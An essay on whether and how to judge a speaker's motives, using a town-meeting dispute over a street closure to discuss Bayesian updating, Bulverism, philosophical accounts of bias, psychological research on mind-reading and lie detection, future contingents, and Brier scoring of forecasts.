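Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. He imagined someone who wants to save Charles pain and also wants Charles out of the way. If that person does something that achieves both, he may be sincerely wrong about which motive he acted on.

The resident's evidence for step 2 is that the man owns a car park and objects to the closure. This may be weak evidence, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that he is acting from interest and that he is sincere, meaning that his opinion of the plan has nothing to do with his takings. A man acting from interest would object 90% of the time, and a sincere one 60% of the time, since plenty of people dislike street closures. She then learns that he once objected to closing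 a street on the other side of town, where he owns nothing. She thinks that only 20% of men acting from interest would have done that, against 70% of sincere ones. The table applies both pieces of evidence in turn to 100 owners like him.

| | Acting from interest | Sincere | Share acting from interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 owners | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Those who object to this closure | 45 | 30 | 60% |
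| Those who had also objected to a closure where they own nothing | 9 | 21 | 30% |

His objection moves her only from 50% to 60%, because sincere people object too. Bayes' rule gives the same result by multiplying the odds by how many times likelier the evidence is if he is acting from interest than if he is sincere. She starts at odds of 1 to 1, and his objection multiplies them by 90/60, giving 1.5 to 1, or 60%. His older objection, to the closure across town, multiplies them by 20/70, giving 3 to 7, or 30%. If he had kept quiet about that closure, 36 of the interested owners and 9 of the sincere ones would remain, and her estimate would have risen to 80%.

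The 90% is the chance that he would object if he were acting from interest, and the 60% is the chance that he is acting from interest, given that he objects. The two are easy to confuse. Someone who sees how well the car park would explain the man's speech has considered only the first. To estimate the second, she also has to ask how likely he would be to make the same speech without a car park, and few people do this in an argument.

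The answer also depends on how sure she was of his greed before he spoke. If she had been 80% sure, the objection would take her to 86% and the news from across town would bring her down to 63%. A neighbour who began at 50% would end up at 30% on the same facts, so they would disagree slightly more than they did at the start. The calculation also assumes that, if we already know his motive, one objection doesn't make the other any likelier. If he belongs to a motorists' club that sends its members to every such meeting, the two objections are closer to one piece of evidence.

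Dividing the owners into "interested" and "sincere" is too simple, because an owner can have both kinds of motive. Suppose instead that 100 owners care only about takings, 100 only about other things, and 100 about both. If 90, 60 and 95 of them object, respectively, there are 245 objectors. Money is a reason for 185 of them (76%) but the only reason for just 90 (37%). So the resident could be fairly confident that the man is thinking of his takings, but would probably be wrong to say that he is thinking only of them. Most of the objectors in the third group would still object if they sold their car parks.

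An interest can explain why a man speaks without explaining why he believes what he says. Perhaps half the town thinks the closure would be hard on older people, but most who think so stayed at home, and the owner came because he has money at stake. If so, his car park is the reason people at the meeting heard this opinion from him, but not the reason he holds it.

### Does the motive count against what he says?

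Even if the resident is right that the business owner objects only because of his takings, it doesn't follow that older customers can manage the walk. C. S. Lewis calls this mistake Bulverism in his essay collection *God in the Dock*. He had invented the word by 1941. Its imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, was five when he heard his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he could assume his opponent was wrong and explain the error, without ever having to refute anything.

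Lewis imagines doing his accounts and concluding that he has a large bank balance. Someone who suspects wishful thinking has to do the sum herself, because she can't learn anything about the balance by studying his psychology. His wishes matter only if he got the sum wrong, in which case they may help to explain the mistake. She can't detect a mistake from the wish alone, because some of the things people want to believe are bound to be true.

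He also noticed that either side of a dispute can argue this way. A critic says that comfortable clergymen had every reason to promise the poor a reward in heaven, and a believer says that modern people have every reason to hope there is no judgment. Both may be right about the motives, but neither has shown whether the religion is true. In the same way, the man could tell the resident that she wants the closure only because it would raise the value of her house.

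Lewis was less careful later in the same essay, where he says that a belief is worthless if it can be explained entirely by causes and not by reasons. If so, a complete psychological explanation of the man's objection would discredit it without anyone checking how far older people can walk. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe criticized a similar argument of his in 1948. She argued that a full account of what caused a person to say something doesn't settle whether the reasons he gives for it are good. Her criticism, if anything, supports the example of the bank balance.

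Logicians call the general mistake of judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of experiments, and the dream is no argument against it. An origin does matter when it is the only support for a belief. Someone who thinks it is noon because she looked at a clock loses her reason for thinking so when she learns that the clock has stopped, though it may still be noon.

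If the meeting has nothing else to go on, the man's word is like the clock. Suppose listeners think there is a 50% chance that many of his customers couldn't manage the walk. If he would say so 90% of the time whether or not it was true, they should stay at 50% after hearing him, because his word is no evidence either way. If he would say it 95% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, they should go up to 61%. They should go below 50% only if he would be more likely to say it when it was false, and few people are like that. So even when step 3 works, it supports the part of its conclusion that says his word is no evidence, and almost never the part that says p is false.

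Scott Aikin (2025) makes the same distinction in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*. An ad hominem argument criticises the speaker to discredit what he says. Aikin argues that facts about the speaker can affect how far to trust his word, but not whether the claim is true. People who accept something on an expert's authority assume that the expert is competent, sincere and fair, so evidence against any of these weakens their reason for accepting it. Listeners who learn of a conflict of interest should therefore look for someone else who can confirm the claim.

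This applies to testimony, where listeners have only the speaker's word. If the man tells the meeting that dozens of his regular customers walk with a stick, his interest matters, because nobody else has watched them park. If he says that the plan leaves 300 metres between the nearest parking space and the chemist, and that the council's guidance allows 50, the audience can check the map and the guidance. Aikin observes that people give arguments so that others need not take their word. Listeners can assess the reasons for themselves, and the speaker's bad character can't make a valid argument invalid.

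He allows some exceptions. A new fact can overturn most everyday arguments. Young adults carrying book bags across a campus are probably students, but not if they are wearing visitors' badges. A listener who is told only about the book bags has to trust the speaker not to be hiding the badges, so the speaker's honesty matters even though he has offered an argument. Similarly, the man may have left out the council's plan to put disabled parking bays outside the chemist. Someone who gains from a policy whether or not it works may also accept weaker evidence for it than the people who would suffer if it failed.

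A car park owner who speaks about parking at a public meeting has an interest in the outcome, but that interest may also make him better informed. He knows who uses the car park, and hardly anyone else in the hall has reason to know. A listener who discounts everything he says about parking ignores the most knowledgeable witness because he is also the most partial. She would do better to believe him when a lie would be easy to expose, such as about how many spaces he has, and to check the rest.

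### Deciding that an opponent is biased

People are more likely to think an opponent is sincere but biased than to accuse him of lying for money, which they rarely do. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), Nathan Ballantyne asks when someone's bias is a good reason to discount what he says. Ballantyne calls this kind of discounting "debunking", and defines a bias as a tendency to form inaccurate or unreasonable opinions on some question. A biased person can be right on a given occasion, but relying on him is risky.

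The crudest way to argue that someone is biased is to reason that I am right, so he is wrong, and since he is clever and knows the facts, he must be biased. Ballantyne rejects this reasoning because it would let anyone dismiss any opponent, including those who know much more about the subject. The reasoning is more respectable when the evidence is overwhelming. Some clever members of the Flat Earth Society have seen the photographs from space, so something other than the evidence must be keeping them from the obvious conclusion. But the evidence is that clear in few of the disagreements people care about, and it certainly isn't in a dispute over closing a street.

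He takes a more promising case from the philosopher David Christensen. After a school music contest, you are sure that Kirsten played better than Aksel. The man next to you disagrees, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the playing, because fathers tend to overrate their children. But Ballantyne adds that if the father is a professional judge of such contests, trained to avoid favouritism, being Aksel's father is no longer enough reason to discount his opinion. So the accuser needs to know that the factor does bias people's judgment, that it applies to this person, and that she has looked properly for anything that might cancel it. The resident knows only the second of these, from the land register.

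The remaining strategy is to start from one's own fairness and conclude that, if one side must be biased, it is the other. The philosopher Richard Fumerton wrote that he thinks he has more self-knowledge than many other academics, and that this gives him a more neutral view of philosophy and politics. He admitted that he risked sounding like "a bit of a jerk". Ballantyne objects that people see bias in others more readily than in themselves, and that checking one's own mind doesn't help, because a biased judgment feels like any other.

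He compares the accuser to a pilot flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet, who knows that thin air muddles people's thinking without their noticing. However sound her fuel calculations seem, she should distrust them until she has checked an oxygen detector. The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues saw the effects of thin air when they shut themselves in a steel chamber and pumped out the air. Two of them meant to stay at very low pressure for an hour, but the people watching saw that they had turned blue and could hardly stand, and let the air back in. One barely legible note from inside the chamber complains that "some bastard has turned tap".

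Ballantyne concludes that people are seldom justified in debunking their opponents, and should therefore hold their controversial opinions less firmly. The first claim depends on psychological findings about people in general, such as Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich's 1999 result that people expect others to be more biased than they turn out to be. He doesn't show how often accusations of bias in real arguments are correct.

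One reply to him is that people can discount an opinion by looking at incentives, without judging anyone's inner life, including their own. Hrishikesh Joshi's *Debunking Creedal Beliefs* makes this kind of case against many political beliefs. A voter loses nothing by being wrong about them, his friends judge him by them, and the evidence is too complicated to check easily, so he has little reason to get them right and some reason to conform. But the accuser has incentives too. The resident will lose nothing if the shops survive, and her allies in the hall were pleased to hear her forecast that they would die. The owner may want the meeting to believe the worst about the closure, but he has a strong reason to forecast its effect on parking correctly when he decides whether to spend money on resurfacing. By Joshi's test, the resident's opinion looks more doubtful than the owner's.

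Thomas Kelly replies more directly to Ballantyne in *Bias* (2022). He argues that people are often rationally required to think that those who disagree with them are biased, even if they know nothing about those people's psychology. This follows from his account of bias as a systematic departure from a norm or a standard of correctness. Suppose there were forty disputed refereeing decisions in a football season, and you think twenty should have gone to the home team. Another spectator thinks thirty-five should have. If you are right, he has made at least fifteen mistakes, and on balance they favour the home team. So if you keep your opinion of the decisions, you have to regard his as biased, even if you don't know which team he supports.

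The spectator can say the same about you. In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, Kelly uses this to explain why people accused of bias so often reply that the accuser is the biased one. He also argues that people could never reliably detect their own biases by introspection, and that even God could not have made people who could. Whether a judgment departs from the right standard depends on more than what is in the judge's mind, just as nobody can tell that a ruler is too short by looking only at the ruler. If Kelly is right, first-person authority doesn't extend to bias. The man can speak with authority about what he believes about his customers, but not about whether he is biased. People can still notice some of their motives. Ballantyne cites a Little League umpire who can feel how hard it is to call a strike against his own child. The umpire knows that he feels the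 pull, but not whether it changed his decisions. In *In defense of bias* (2025), Kelly acknowledges that the credibility of some of his claims depends on further empirical research.

Kelly's argument supports the resident less than it seems to. It needs a pattern of errors, and she has one objection from one man. Even with a pattern, it would show only how he judges, not why. In the football example, you could be quite sure that the other spectator's decisions lean one way without knowing whether he loves the home team, hates the visitors or was misled by the view from his seat. A record of the objector's past judgments could support the claim that his judgments about traffic are biased. But "He only objects because he owns the car park" is a mind-reading claim and needs evidence of its own.

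Kelly also says that an unbiased person may rely on being unbiased to conclude that the opponent is the biased one, even though a biased opponent would reason the same way. Jonathan Matheson (2024) argues against this in *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question*. One of his objections uses an old thought experiment about two people with identical experiences, one in the ordinary world and the other deceived by a demon. Most people feel that the two are equally reasonable in their beliefs, although only one is right. Two opponents who reason the same way about each other's bias would then be equally reasonable too.

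The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar point with a man who was born with a reliable inner compass but has no evidence that he has one. Someone blindfolds him, spins him round and asks him to point north. He gets it right ten times out of ten but never learns the results. The reviewer thinks the man is reliable, but no more rational than a person who guesses. An unbiased person with no evidence of being unbiased would be in the same position.

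In *Bias Defended* (2024), Kelly replies to Matheson that an unbiased person will generally be better placed to resist doubts that arise from disagreement. He may be right, since someone who has judged the evidence fairly has a merit that her opponent lacks. But as advice about what to say, his position has the same defect as Zack Davis's rule on LessWrong that he may claim to know someone's mind better than they do when he in fact does. People who are wrong will think it applies to them. The neighbours in the hall, who hear the resident and the owner call each other biased, can't use it either, because they don't yet know which of them is fair-minded. They can instead spend a morning at the car park and count how many of the drivers have trouble walking.

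## How well people read other minds

The resident at the town meeting guessed the car-park owner's motive from an entry in the land register. She might have guessed better by studying his face, listening to him more closely, imagining herself in his place or asking him. Psychologists have tested all four methods, and also whether people can tell when their guesses are good.

### Scoring a guess against a person's own account

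Around 1990, the social psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed a way to score guesses about what another person is thinking or feeling, using that person's own account as the right answer. Researchers film someone having a conversation or answering questions. The person then watches the recording, which stops at certain moments, and at each stop he writes down what he was thinking or feeling. Other people watch the same recording with the same stops and write down what they believe he was thinking or feeling. Raters compare each guess with his account and score it, often from 0 (different content) to 3 (captures the gist).

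Ickes called this skill empathic accuracy. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds*, prefer a more neutral name because people can use the skill to exploit others as well as to help them. They also explain why the right answer has to come from the person on film. Researchers can check a judgment of someone's personality against what his friends say or how he behaves, as Vazire did, but they have no such record of his passing thoughts.

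The method therefore measures how well a guess matches a person's account of his thoughts, not whether that account is true. Suppose the owner watches a film of the meeting and writes, "I was thinking about my older customers," when he was really thinking about his takings. A viewer who guessed "his takings" would score nothing, and one who believed his speech would get full marks. The same would happen if he had misremembered his thoughts. The method also tests guesses about what people were thinking, not why they acted. The shoppers who picked the right-hand stockings without knowing why could have sincerely reported their thoughts and still left out the real cause.

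Another method asks the person on film to watch the recording and turn a dial to show how good or bad he felt from moment to moment. Viewers also turn a dial to show how they think he felt. This method needs no raters, but it still relies on his own report of his feelings. In one study that used both methods, people's scores on one did not correlate with their scores on the other. Hodges and colleagues also find little firm evidence that some people are reliably better than others at guessing thoughts, so being "good at reading people" may not be a single skill, or a lasting one.

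Scores on Ickes's test are usually low. In Hodges and Kezer's *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (2021), 326 White American students watched filmed interviews with nine young men who had grown up in the Middle East, and guessed what the men had been thinking. The average guess scored 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Earlier studies had found higher scores, but this task was hard because the men were strangers from another culture who mostly weren't saying what they were thinking. One man, when asked to describe himself, said that he didn't like doing so. He later reported that he had been thinking about a recent idea of his, "don't follow yourself".

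Even so, viewers did better when their guesses stayed close to what the men were saying. This helped most when the men were speaking their thoughts aloud, and a little when they weren't. Similarly, in earlier experiments, people who only heard a recording guessed about as well as people who saw and heard it. People who saw the picture without intelligible words did much worse, worse even than people who had only a written transcript. Popular advice that body language reveals more than words is therefore roughly backwards, at least for guessing thoughts.

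Viewers' guesses were also slightly more accurate when they matched stereotypes. To identify the stereotypes, the researchers had asked 60 other students what a stereotypical Middle Eastern man would think about each interview question. They had expected viewers who relied on such ideas to do worse. Hodges and Kezer suggest that the stereotypes were milder than they had anticipated. Assistants who sorted the themes called 25 neutral, 18 negative and 16 positive. A stereotype can work like a rough base rate. A resident who guessed that a car-park owner was thinking about parking fees would probably be right more often than someone who guessed at random.

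### Imagining yourself in someone's place, and asking

Most people expect that imagining another person's perspective will help them understand that person better. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, described a test of this to 336 people, and 68% predicted that participants told to do so would be more accurate. The researchers expected the same and ran 25 experiments to look for the improvement.

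In each experiment, some participants were told to imagine being the person they were judging, while a control group got no such instruction. The first 15 experiments used standard tests with strangers, such as naming the emotion in a photographed face or telling real smiles from fake ones. Nine more asked people to predict the tastes and opinions of partners or new acquaintances, or how a colleague in a role-play saw things. In the last experiment, romantic partners used a seven-point scale to predict each other's answers to 20 statements, such as whether they would like to spend a year in London or Paris.

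| Task | Blind guessing | No special instruction | Told to imagine being the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in a face (24 photographs) | 6 | 18–20 | 17–19 |
| Emotion in a posture (24 photographs) | 6 | 17 | 16 |
| State of mind, from the eyes alone (36 photographs) | 9 | 24–25 | 23–25 |
| Real or fake smile (20 videos) | 10 | 12–14 | 12–14 |
| True or false answer (10 videos) | 5 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
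| Partner's exact answer (20 opinions) | 3 | 4.9 | 4.0 |

The table gives average numbers of correct answers, with ranges where Eyal and colleagues ran a test several times. People did well at naming posed emotions in faces but poorly at guessing a partner's opinions. Telling people to put themselves in the other person's place didn't help with any of these tasks. Over all 25 experiments, people given this instruction were slightly less accurate, scoring 0.23 standard deviations lower (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). If scores follow a bell curve, about 41% of them did better than the average person who wasn't given the instruction. The difference was statistically significant in only a few experiments, and accuracy was higher with the instruction in one test of smiles, so it is safer to conclude that the instruction doesn't help than that it does harm.

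The instruction to imagine being another person did make people less self-centred. In one task, a girl puts her violin in a blue box and leaves, and her sister moves it to a red one. People who know where the violin is tend to overestimate the chance that the girl will look in the red box, and those who imagined being her did so less. But setting aside your own view only helps if you replace it with something more accurate. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming they agreed about everything.

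These experiments suggest only that, once people are already thinking about someone's mind, thinking harder about it adds little. The control group was also trying to guess what someone else thought, so the experiments don't show what happens when a person considers the other side for the first time. A councillor who had forgotten that car-park owners have customers might learn something by imagining being an owner.

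Asking worked much better. In the last experiment, one partner in each of 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, predicted the other's responses to 20 statements. Some predictors first had five minutes to ask their partners about all the statements, without using the numerical scale. They got 8.6 responses exactly right, against 4.9 for the control group. Others could ask about only half of the statements. They did better than the control group on the statements they had discussed, but not on the rest.

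The partners had no reason to hide whether they wanted to live in Paris, whereas an owner whose neighbours have just called him greedy has a good reason to hide his interest in his takings. Eyal and colleagues grant that people sometimes lie or don't know their own minds. They argue that asking should be compared with other methods, not with perfection. In their experiments the alternative was guessing, and the guesses were usually wrong.

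### Judging whether someone is lying

In "Accuracy of Deception Judgments" (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 people who had judged, without training or equipment, whether speakers were lying. On average, these people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

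A listener learns little from her own impression that a man is lying, because people get that impression from 47% of liars and from 39% of people telling the truth. If she thought beforehand that there was an even chance he was lying, the impression should raise her estimate only to 47/(47 + 39), or about 55%. If only a fifth of speakers at such meetings lie, then out of 100 speakers she will suspect about 9 of the 20 liars and 31 of the 80 honest people, so only about 23% of those she suspects will be lying.

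Most of the speakers in this research were lying for an experiment and had little to lose, and critics argue that lies with more at stake are easier to detect. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers who were motivated to be believed tended to look deceptive, so an honest owner who is anxious to convince the meeting may look guilty. Bond and DePaulo also found that people judge lies better when they can hear the speaker than when they can only see him, which fits the results on guessing thoughts.

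### Whether people know when they have guessed right

Eyal and colleagues tested lie detection by showing 81 people ten short videos. On average, people got about five right, no better than chance, but believed they had got between six and seven right. Couples in the last experiment overestimated themselves by more. The control group thought they had matched their partners exactly on 12.6 of the 20 statements, but had matched them on 4.9. Those who had asked their partners about every statement thought they had matched 14.8, but had matched 8.6. Asking raised the real score more than the estimated score, and those who had asked were hardly more confident than the rest on a scale from 0 to 10.

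The scoring may explain part of the overestimate. Someone who predicts a 6 when her partner answered 5 has understood him fairly well, and may not realise how often she misses by a point. But the scoring doesn't explain why people who had been given nearly all the answers were barely more confident than people who were guessing.

Epley and Eyal (2019), in *Through a looking glass, darkly*, conclude from findings like these that people trying to read someone's mind seem largely unable to tell whether their method is a good one, and will therefore undervalue asking the person. Eyal and colleagues describe another example, in which people guessed how someone had felt while looking at a series of emotional pictures. Some watched a film of that person's face, and others looked at the pictures. Those who saw the pictures were far more accurate, but people greatly overestimated how well they could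 read the face.

People who don't know which method works may still have some sense of which of their answers are right. *Seeing Through Each Other's Hearts* (Arslanova, Galvez-Pol and colleagues, 2022) tested this by showing 143 viewers paired videos of two people sitting still, with a square between them that changed colour in time with one person's heartbeat. Viewers said whose heartbeat it was and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The correct answers came from an electrocardiogram, so the test didn't rely on self-report.

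Viewers were right 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. Confident people were hardly more accurate than hesitant ones (the correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But viewers were slightly more confident when they were right, averaging 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10 after correct answers and 4.1 after wrong ones. The difference is too large to be chance, so people do have some insight into their guesses, but it is too small to be much use to someone deciding whether to speak. The gap was wider among viewers who did better, so the worst guessers had the least warning that they were guessing badly.

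People judged their own accuracy much better in *A Quick Measure of Theory of Mind in Autistic Adults* (Brewer, Young and colleagues, 2021). Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think, feel and intend. Participants watched six short acted scenes involving things like sarcasm, a bluff or a white lie, chose one of four explanations for each, and gave their confidence as a percentage. The 75 non-autistic adults averaged 5.3 out of 6. When they were 90–100% sure, they were right about as often as they expected, and when they were less sure, slightly more often.

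The 96 autistic adults averaged 4.2 and were overconfident. When they were 90–100% sure, they were right about 80% of the time. But autistic adults who scored 5 or 6 were as well calibrated as non-autistic adults with the same scores. Much of the good calibration may have come from how easy the scenes were. The same participants found six scenes about physical events harder, and on those the non-autistic adults were overconfident too. Writers had also given each scene one correct interpretation, which a real quarrel doesn't have.

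*Metacognitive monitoring and calibration in the vocal emotion recognition task* (Sinvani and Fogel-Grinvald, 2026) tested how well people recognise emotions in a voice when the words don't help. Actors recorded the same Hebrew sentence, meaning "Oh really, I cannot believe it", in angry, sad, happy, frightened, surprised and neutral voices. A hundred listeners each heard 18 recordings, named the emotion and rated their confidence from 0 to 6. They recognised sadness best and did poorly on fear, but their confidence varied little between emotions. They were generally overconfident, though least so about sadness.

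The researchers measured overconfidence by dividing the ratings by six and comparing the results with the share of correct answers. A listener who circles 5 may not mean that she is right five times in six, so the size of the overconfidence is doubtful. But the conversion doesn't affect the finding that listeners felt about equally sure whether conditions made their task easy or hard, which was also true of the couples. The resident's feeling that she has seen through the owner is therefore weak evidence that she has. She would probably feel about as sure if she had talked to him for an hour or never met him.

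### Reading opponents

Nearly everyone in these experiments was guessing about a stranger or a partner with whom they had no dispute. People can become worse at reading someone's mind when they might dislike what they find there. Hodges and colleagues describe couples who had to discuss how attractive other people were. People were less accurate about their partners' thoughts when the discussion threatened their relationship. Opponents in a political conflict have an even stronger reason to believe what suits them about each other.

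*Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) reports five studies of 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Participants rated how far each side in their conflict was driven by love of its own people and by hatred of the other side. In all three populations, people attributed their own side's part in the conflict more to love than to hate, and the other side's more to hate than to love. The researchers named this bias the motive attribution asymmetry. Israelis who showed it more strongly were also less hopeful and less willing to compromise.

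These ratings don't measure accuracy in Ickes's sense, because the researchers had no independent way to find out either group's motives. But each group's account of its own motives conflicts with its opponents' account, and they can't both be right. The opponents may be too harsh, or the members may flatter themselves, as Vazire would expect with a quality that everybody wants to have. Boston College's *BC psychologist points to motive attribution as prime factor* attributes the disagreement to the evidence people see. They see their own side caring for one another, but rarely see their rivals outside a fight. If so, people on each side could reason carefully and still reach opposite conclusions.

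Imagining the other side's point of view didn't remove the bias. In an experiment in the paper's supplement, Waytz and colleagues told some participants to take the perspective of a typical Palestinian, and others to imagine how that person cares for family and feels pain when a loved one dies. A control group only thought about a typical Palestinian in the context of the conflict. All three groups gave very different ratings for love and hate, and neither instruction changed the pattern.

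The bias shrank when the researchers offered Democrats and Republicans money for judging the other party's motives accurately. The payment gave them no new information about the other party, so they must either have had a more generous estimate available or have been exaggerating. Exaggeration fits the findings of Vesga and colleagues on beliefs that express loyalty. The resident who would put up a poster about the dying street but wouldn't bet on it may likewise think better of the owner than her speech suggested. A more sceptical reading is that participants guessed which answer the researchers would pay for.

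Jeffrey Lees and Mina Cikara, in "Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts" (2020), asked people how an opposing group would feel about something their own group had done, then compared the guesses with that group's answers. People consistently expected more disapproval than there was. In American politics, those who overestimated it more were also more likely to think the other party obstructed them on purpose, and telling people the real figures led them to judge its motives less harshly. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated two of the experiments in 2021 with 10,207 people in 26 countries, and found broadly the same errors and the same benefit from correcting them.

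People in a dispute also tend to think they understand their opponents better than their opponents understand them. *You Don't Know Me, But I Know You* (Pronin et al., 2001) called this the illusion of asymmetric insight and reported six studies of it. In one, students chose from drawings of icebergs submerged to different depths, picking one to show how much of a close friend's true self they could see and one to show how much of theirs the friend could see. They generally thought they could see more of the friend. In the second, college roommates also thought they knew themselves better than their peers knew themselves. In the sixth, members of opposing groups, such as liberals and conservatives, believed their own group understood the other better than the other understood them.

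Someone who claims to understand a friend better than the friend understands them may well be right, since some people do. But when two roommates each claim this about the other, at least one is wrong. The studies show that the illusion exists, but not who has it. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper, in *Explaining the Illusion of Asymmetric Insight*, describe the effect as well documented by a series of experiments, though direct replications of the original six studies are hard to find.

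They are less satisfied with the existing explanations, which they think either reverse cause and effect or don't fit the detailed results. Pronin and colleagues suggested that people treat private thoughts and feelings as the best guide to themselves, but visible behaviour as the best guide to everyone else. Pronin later developed this idea as the introspection illusion. On that account, the resident judges the owner by his car park and his speech, but judges herself by her own good intentions. The owner judges her by her speech too, in which she has just accused him of greed.

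## What can be known about the future

The owner already had his motive when the resident accused him, but what she predicted about the shops hadn't happened yet. Philosophers have disagreed since Aristotle about whether a forecast like hers can be true or false when someone makes it. Psychologists have mostly asked how often forecasts come true and whether the people who make them learn from the results.

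### Is a statement about tomorrow true today?

Aristotle, in *De Interpretatione* 9, accepted that a statement about the past or present must be either true or false. He doubted that this holds for "There will be a sea battle tomorrow." If that statement is already true, it seems that the battle must happen, and if it is already false, that it can't. Either way, it would be pointless for the admirals to discuss tonight whether to fight. Aristotle thought the outcome was still open, and on the usual reading he concluded that the statement is not yet true or false. He still held that "Either there will be a sea battle tomorrow or there won't" is true today.

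The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* describes the main alternatives. William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century philosopher, thought that such statements are already true or false. One possible future is the one that will happen, and a prediction of a battle is true if that future contains one. This doesn't make the battle inevitable. If Rob says during a horse race that Frisco will win, and Frisco does, Bob can tell him "You were right" without believing that the other horses never had a chance. Critics find it hard to see what could make one possible future the actual one before it arrives.

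Some modern philosophers follow Aristotle in holding that a forecast is true only if it comes true in every possible future, and false only if it comes true in none. This explains why "either there will be a battle or there won't" is true today. But it also means that "The sun will rise tomorrow" isn't true if there is any chance that it won't, even though people say the sentence without hesitation. John MacFarlane argues that a forecast has no truth value when somebody makes it, but that people looking back during the battle can correctly call it true. A few philosophers hold that all forecasts of events that may or may not happen are false, because "will" implies that the event is inevitable. In notes on that view, MacFarlane asks how it could then ever be rational to bet on a sea battle.

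A speaker can decide how confident to be without settling this dispute. Iacona and Iaquinto (2021), in *Credible Futures*, compare "I will have breakfast tomorrow", said by someone with a full kitchen and regular habits, with "The coin will land heads". Believing that this person will have breakfast is much more reasonable than believing the opposite, while heads is no more credible than tails. Yet all of these theories treat the two cases alike. If breakfast forecasts have no truth value yet, neither do coin forecasts, and if one of the breakfast forecasts is already true, so is one of the coin forecasts. The difference must therefore come from something other than truth, and Iacona and Iaquinto trace it to how likely the possible futures are. If tomorrow could go in ten equally likely ways and it rains in nine of them, the credibility of "It will rain tomorrow" is 0.9, whichever of the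 ten comes about.

A credible forecast can turn out false. If you expect to eat breakfast and an earthquake destroys your house first, your forecast was wrong but reasonable. If a hypnotist had instead made you say that you would miss breakfast, you would have been right without having any reason to believe it.

One objection is that some of the theories leave no room for these degrees of confidence. If you know that a statement is neither true nor false, it is hard to explain how you can be 50% confident in it. Williams (2008), in *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future*, considers a defence on which opinions about the future are like opinions about what happens in a story, but thinks it faces major obstacles. This difficulty is a reason to doubt the theory, not the confidence. Cariani and Santorio, in *Selection Function Semantics for Will*, imagine a colleague, Cynthia, who tosses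 a fair coin each morning to choose between two baseball caps. It is plainly reasonable to be 50% confident that she will wear the Giants cap tomorrow, and they require any account of "will" to allow for this.

So the resident's opponents can't dismiss her forecast by saying that nobody knows the future, and she can't use that as an excuse for giving no evidence. It is a separate question whether she must know that the shops will close before she can assert it without qualification.

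### When a prediction can be checked

Predictions differ in when the answer arrives, and some never get one.

| When the answer comes | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Soon | "The council will reject the plan on Tuesday." | Tuesday's vote |
| Late | "This will be a street of houses by 2080." | A look at the street, probably after the speaker's death |
| Only if a condition is met | "If the council rejects the plan, the shops will be dead in two years." | A count of shops, but only if the council rejects the plan |
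| Never | "Without the plan, the shops would have died." | Nothing, once the council has adopted the plan |

Nobody can test the resident's forecast unless the council rejects her plan. The same is true of other warnings meant to prevent a disaster, so the public record of tested warnings consists largely of those that people ignored.

Organisers of forecasting competitions usually cancel a conditional question if its condition is not met, and don't score it. This is fair to the forecaster, but nobody learns whether she was right. The resident could still show good judgment by making the same forecast about several towns whose councils have recently turned down such plans. If she does well on those, her neighbours have some reason to trust her forecast about their own street.

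### Scoring a forecast

To score the resident's forecast, somebody has to decide what "dead" means. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues apply what they call the clairvoyance test. A question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will the shops be dead in two years?" fails, because a clairvoyant who saw 14 empty shopfronts and a vape shop wouldn't know what to reply. She could say instead:

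"If the council rejects the plan on Tuesday, I think there is a 70% chance that at least 20 of the street's 40 shopfronts will be empty two years later, by the council's count."

She would still have to say whether a shop that is closed for redecorating counts as empty. But she can already compare the rewritten forecast with what has happened so far. Suppose four of the forty shops closed last year and nobody replaced them. If a tenth of the remaining shops close each year, about 32 will be left after two years. To lose 20, the street would have to lose about 29% of its shops each year, nearly three times the recent rate. She may have reasons to expect that, but 70% now looks high.

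The usual way to score a forecast with a number in it is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the score is

(f − x)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If she says 70% and the shops do close, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If they don't, she scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

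One score is weak evidence of skill, so forecasters average many scores. Suppose someone makes ten claims and six come true. The table shows her average score if she gives all ten the same probability.

| Probability given | Score for each of the six that came true | Score for each of the four that didn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.3625 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
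| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A person who says "95%" and is right six times in ten does worse than someone who answers "50%" to everything. A person who states all ten claims flatly, if we read a flat statement as 100%, does worse still. Her best choice is 60%, the frequency with which she is actually right. This is true in general. If a share p of the claims come true and the forecaster always says f, the average score is

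(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

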